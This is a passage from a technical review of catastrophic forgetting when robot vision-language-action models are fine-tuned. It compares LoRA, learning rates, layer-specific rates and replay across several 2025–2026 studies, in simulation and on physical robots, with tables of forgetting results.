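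Such failures could come from steps that are too large. Hu and colleagues used their training software's default learning rate of 0.00002 and did not vary it for plain training. They kept the same rate for the versions without LoRA and with the small network. Full fine-tuning failed at that rate, but the experiment cannot show that LoRA is necessary at every rate, or how sensitive the successful version is to its learning rate.

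Measurements of the weight changes do not settle the same question. With a LoRA rank of 512, the average effective rank of the changes was 303, close to the 325 for full fine-tuning, yet forgetting was only 0.6 points, so low rank does not explain why the model forgot so little. Hu and colleagues point out that full fine-tuning spread its changes much less evenly across layers. But its changes were also about ten times as large by the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), at 4.31 compared with 0.42. A lower learning rate might have reduced this difference in size.

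They explain the benefit of a large model by the number of directions in which its weights can move. Two random directions in a space with very many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so an update for a new task should rarely point towards weights that matter for old ones. To test this, they calculated

$$E_F = \frac{\sum_i f_i g_i^2}{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

where $g_i$ is the new task's gradient for weight *i* and $f_i$ is that weight's Fisher information for the pretraining tasks. The result is the average curvature of the old loss along the new gradient. It was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one. This supports the explanation, but they divided each network's Fisher values by its own largest value, so the two numbers are on different scales. The measure also leaves out the size of the steps.

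### Could a lower rate replace LoRA?

Results outside robotics conflict. In their work on optimizers, Liu and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on GPT-2, an early language model. LoRA forgot less when they trained each method only at the learning rate where it learned best. But across a range of learning rates, full fine-tuning generally gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

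*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the opposite with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. After full fine-tuning on satellite photographs, CLIP reached 97.2% accuracy on them and retained 41.2% of its accuracy on CIFAR-100 photographs. With LoRA, it reached 95.2% and retained 86.4%. Full fine-tuning retained only 55.0% even at the lowest of four learning rates.

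Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*. Their merging method is listed as RETAIN in the LIBERO table. They fine-tuned a pretrained model to put mugs on plates, then tested it on that task in familiar and changed conditions, and on its earlier general skills.

At a learning rate above the study's usual 0.000025, success on all three tests fell to near zero. At a lower rate, the model still did well on the new task in familiar conditions and lost less of its general skill, though this loss kept growing during training. It did worse on the new task in changed conditions, possibly because it had not learned the task fully.

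Layer-specific learning rates are still used. *VLA-GSE* (2026) trains its vision-language part at 0.00001 and its action layers at 0.0001, the same tenfold ratio as in the LIBERO experiment. It also cites a case that shows why the vision-language layers need protection, in which training on robot data alone reduced a vision-language model's score on an object-recognition test from 88.87% to 0.04%.

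### Imitation learning with and without replay

In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied robots that learn from demonstrations. They trained two pretrained models of about 3 billion weights, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, on four LIBERO sequences of ten tasks each. For comparison, they trained small policies of 15 to 26 million weights, mostly from scratch.

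The pretrained models' resistance to forgetting depends on replay. In tests on two of the sequences, they lost 56 to 76 points without it and 54 to 77 points with EWC, which barely helped. With replay that drew half the training data from 1,000 stored time steps per earlier task, the change ranged from a gain of 7 points to a loss of 8.

The next table shows how much forgetting remained with smaller stores, in percentage points, averaged over three sequences. A store of 1,000 steps holds at most about a fifth of a task's data.

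| Stored steps per task | Pi0 | GR00T | Small transformer policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 75 | 71 |
| 100 | 12 | 18 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 2 | 26 |

With ten stored steps, GR00T lost about 79% of its initial success, and the small policy lost about 97%. GR00T's success rate fell further in absolute terms because it started higher.

Pi0 also trained at a lower learning rate than the small policies (0.000025 versus 0.0001), so smaller updates may account for some of its advantage. GR00T used the same rate as the small policies and still forgot far less with 100 or 1,000 stored steps, so the nominal learning rate cannot explain the whole difference.

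GR00T is also an extreme case of layer-specific learning rates. Its vision and language parts were frozen, a learning rate of zero, and only its action layers were trained. Without replay, it still lost about 75 points, because freezing the other layers could not preserve skills that depended on the action layers. In Pi0, where both parts were trained, swapping components between training stages suggested that changes to the vision-language part caused most of the forgetting.

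Much of Pi0's lost skill was easy to recover. After Pi0 had learned a further task, Liu, Kim and colleagues took its vision-language part and retrained the model on the previous task. Pi0 regained its earlier peak in 6% to 11% of the original training time, while the small transformer policy needed 33% to 187%. A pretrained model can therefore retain much of what it learned about a task even when its success rate is low. The agents in *Continual World*, by contrast, did not learn a task faster when they returned to it.

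### Ten tasks on real robots

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied forgetting on physical robots in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*. They collected 4,000 demonstrations of ten tasks, five using one arm and five using two, including hanging up a cup, pressing a button and folding a T-shirt. They updated all 2.7 billion weights of the model π0.5, with a peak learning rate of 0.00005. Scores ranged from 0 to 100, with partial credit for incomplete tasks.

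With plain sequential training, the model lost an average of 81.0 points on the earlier one-arm tasks and 68.6 on the earlier two-arm tasks. It had averaged about 99 and 93 on those tasks right after learning them, calculated by adding the losses to the final scores. With replay, its final average was 97.2 on both sequences, and its scores on earlier tasks improved slightly. The replay runs took 5,000 steps per later task instead of 4,000 to keep the expected number of steps on new data the same, so better retention did not require less training on new tasks.

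The amount of replay still mattered. When 5% of training batches came from the store, scores on earlier tasks fell by 21.1 points. They rose by 1.5 points at 20% and by 8.7 points at 50%, but at 50% the model learned new tasks less well.

Zhu and colleagues also found a cause of failure that a lower learning rate cannot fix. Robot models output numbers on a standard scale, and software converts those numbers into movements. If an output of 0.5 means 5 centimetres for one task and 10 for the next, the same output produces the wrong movement even if no weight has changed. Using the first task's conversion for every task worked best.

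### Where the robot studies disagree

Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated benchmarks underestimate forgetting. They say that the benchmark tasks are narrow, that the models may have seen similar data in pretraining, and that both simulation studies calculated the action scale from the whole sequence, including tasks the robot had not yet reached. They also say that their own robots forgot more than the earlier simulations suggested. The table compares the designs and results. Forgetting is in points, and negative numbers mean improvement.

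| | Hu and colleagues | Liu, Kim and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | On-policy reinforcement learning | Imitation | Imitation |
| Robots | Simulated | Simulated | Physical |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.000025 (Pi0), 0.0001 (GR00T) | 0.00005 at its peak |
| Forgetting without replay | −2.4 to 1.0 | 56 to 76 | 69 to 81 |
| Forgetting with replay | −0.2 to 4.7 | −7 to 8 | −1.9 to −1.5 |

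Whether a run used replay explains much of the apparent conflict. Both imitation studies found severe forgetting without replay and little with it. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026) likewise reports average forgetting of 76.8 points for sequential supervised training on ten LIBERO tasks, and Hu and colleagues' own supervised run lost 78.7 points.

On-policy reinforcement learning without replay caused almost no forgetting, which is unusual. The real-robot study does not contradict this result, because that study used demonstrations and updated every weight. A direct test would repeat the reinforcement learning on physical robots, with tasks that the model cannot already do. It should also compare learning rates after the same amount of new learning, as Marek and colleagues did with small language models, because none of these three robot studies made that comparison.

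Low forgetting in familiar scenes can also hide other losses. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) reproduced Pi0's results with replay on LIBERO, where forgetting ranged from −3.6 to 2.6 points. They then tested the same tasks with changes such as new lighting, camera positions or wording. Success was already lower in these altered scenes right after the model learned a task, and it fell by a further 16 to 48 points on average after training on later tasks. The replay store held only examples from the original scenes, so the model had no data to correct the losses in the altered ones.
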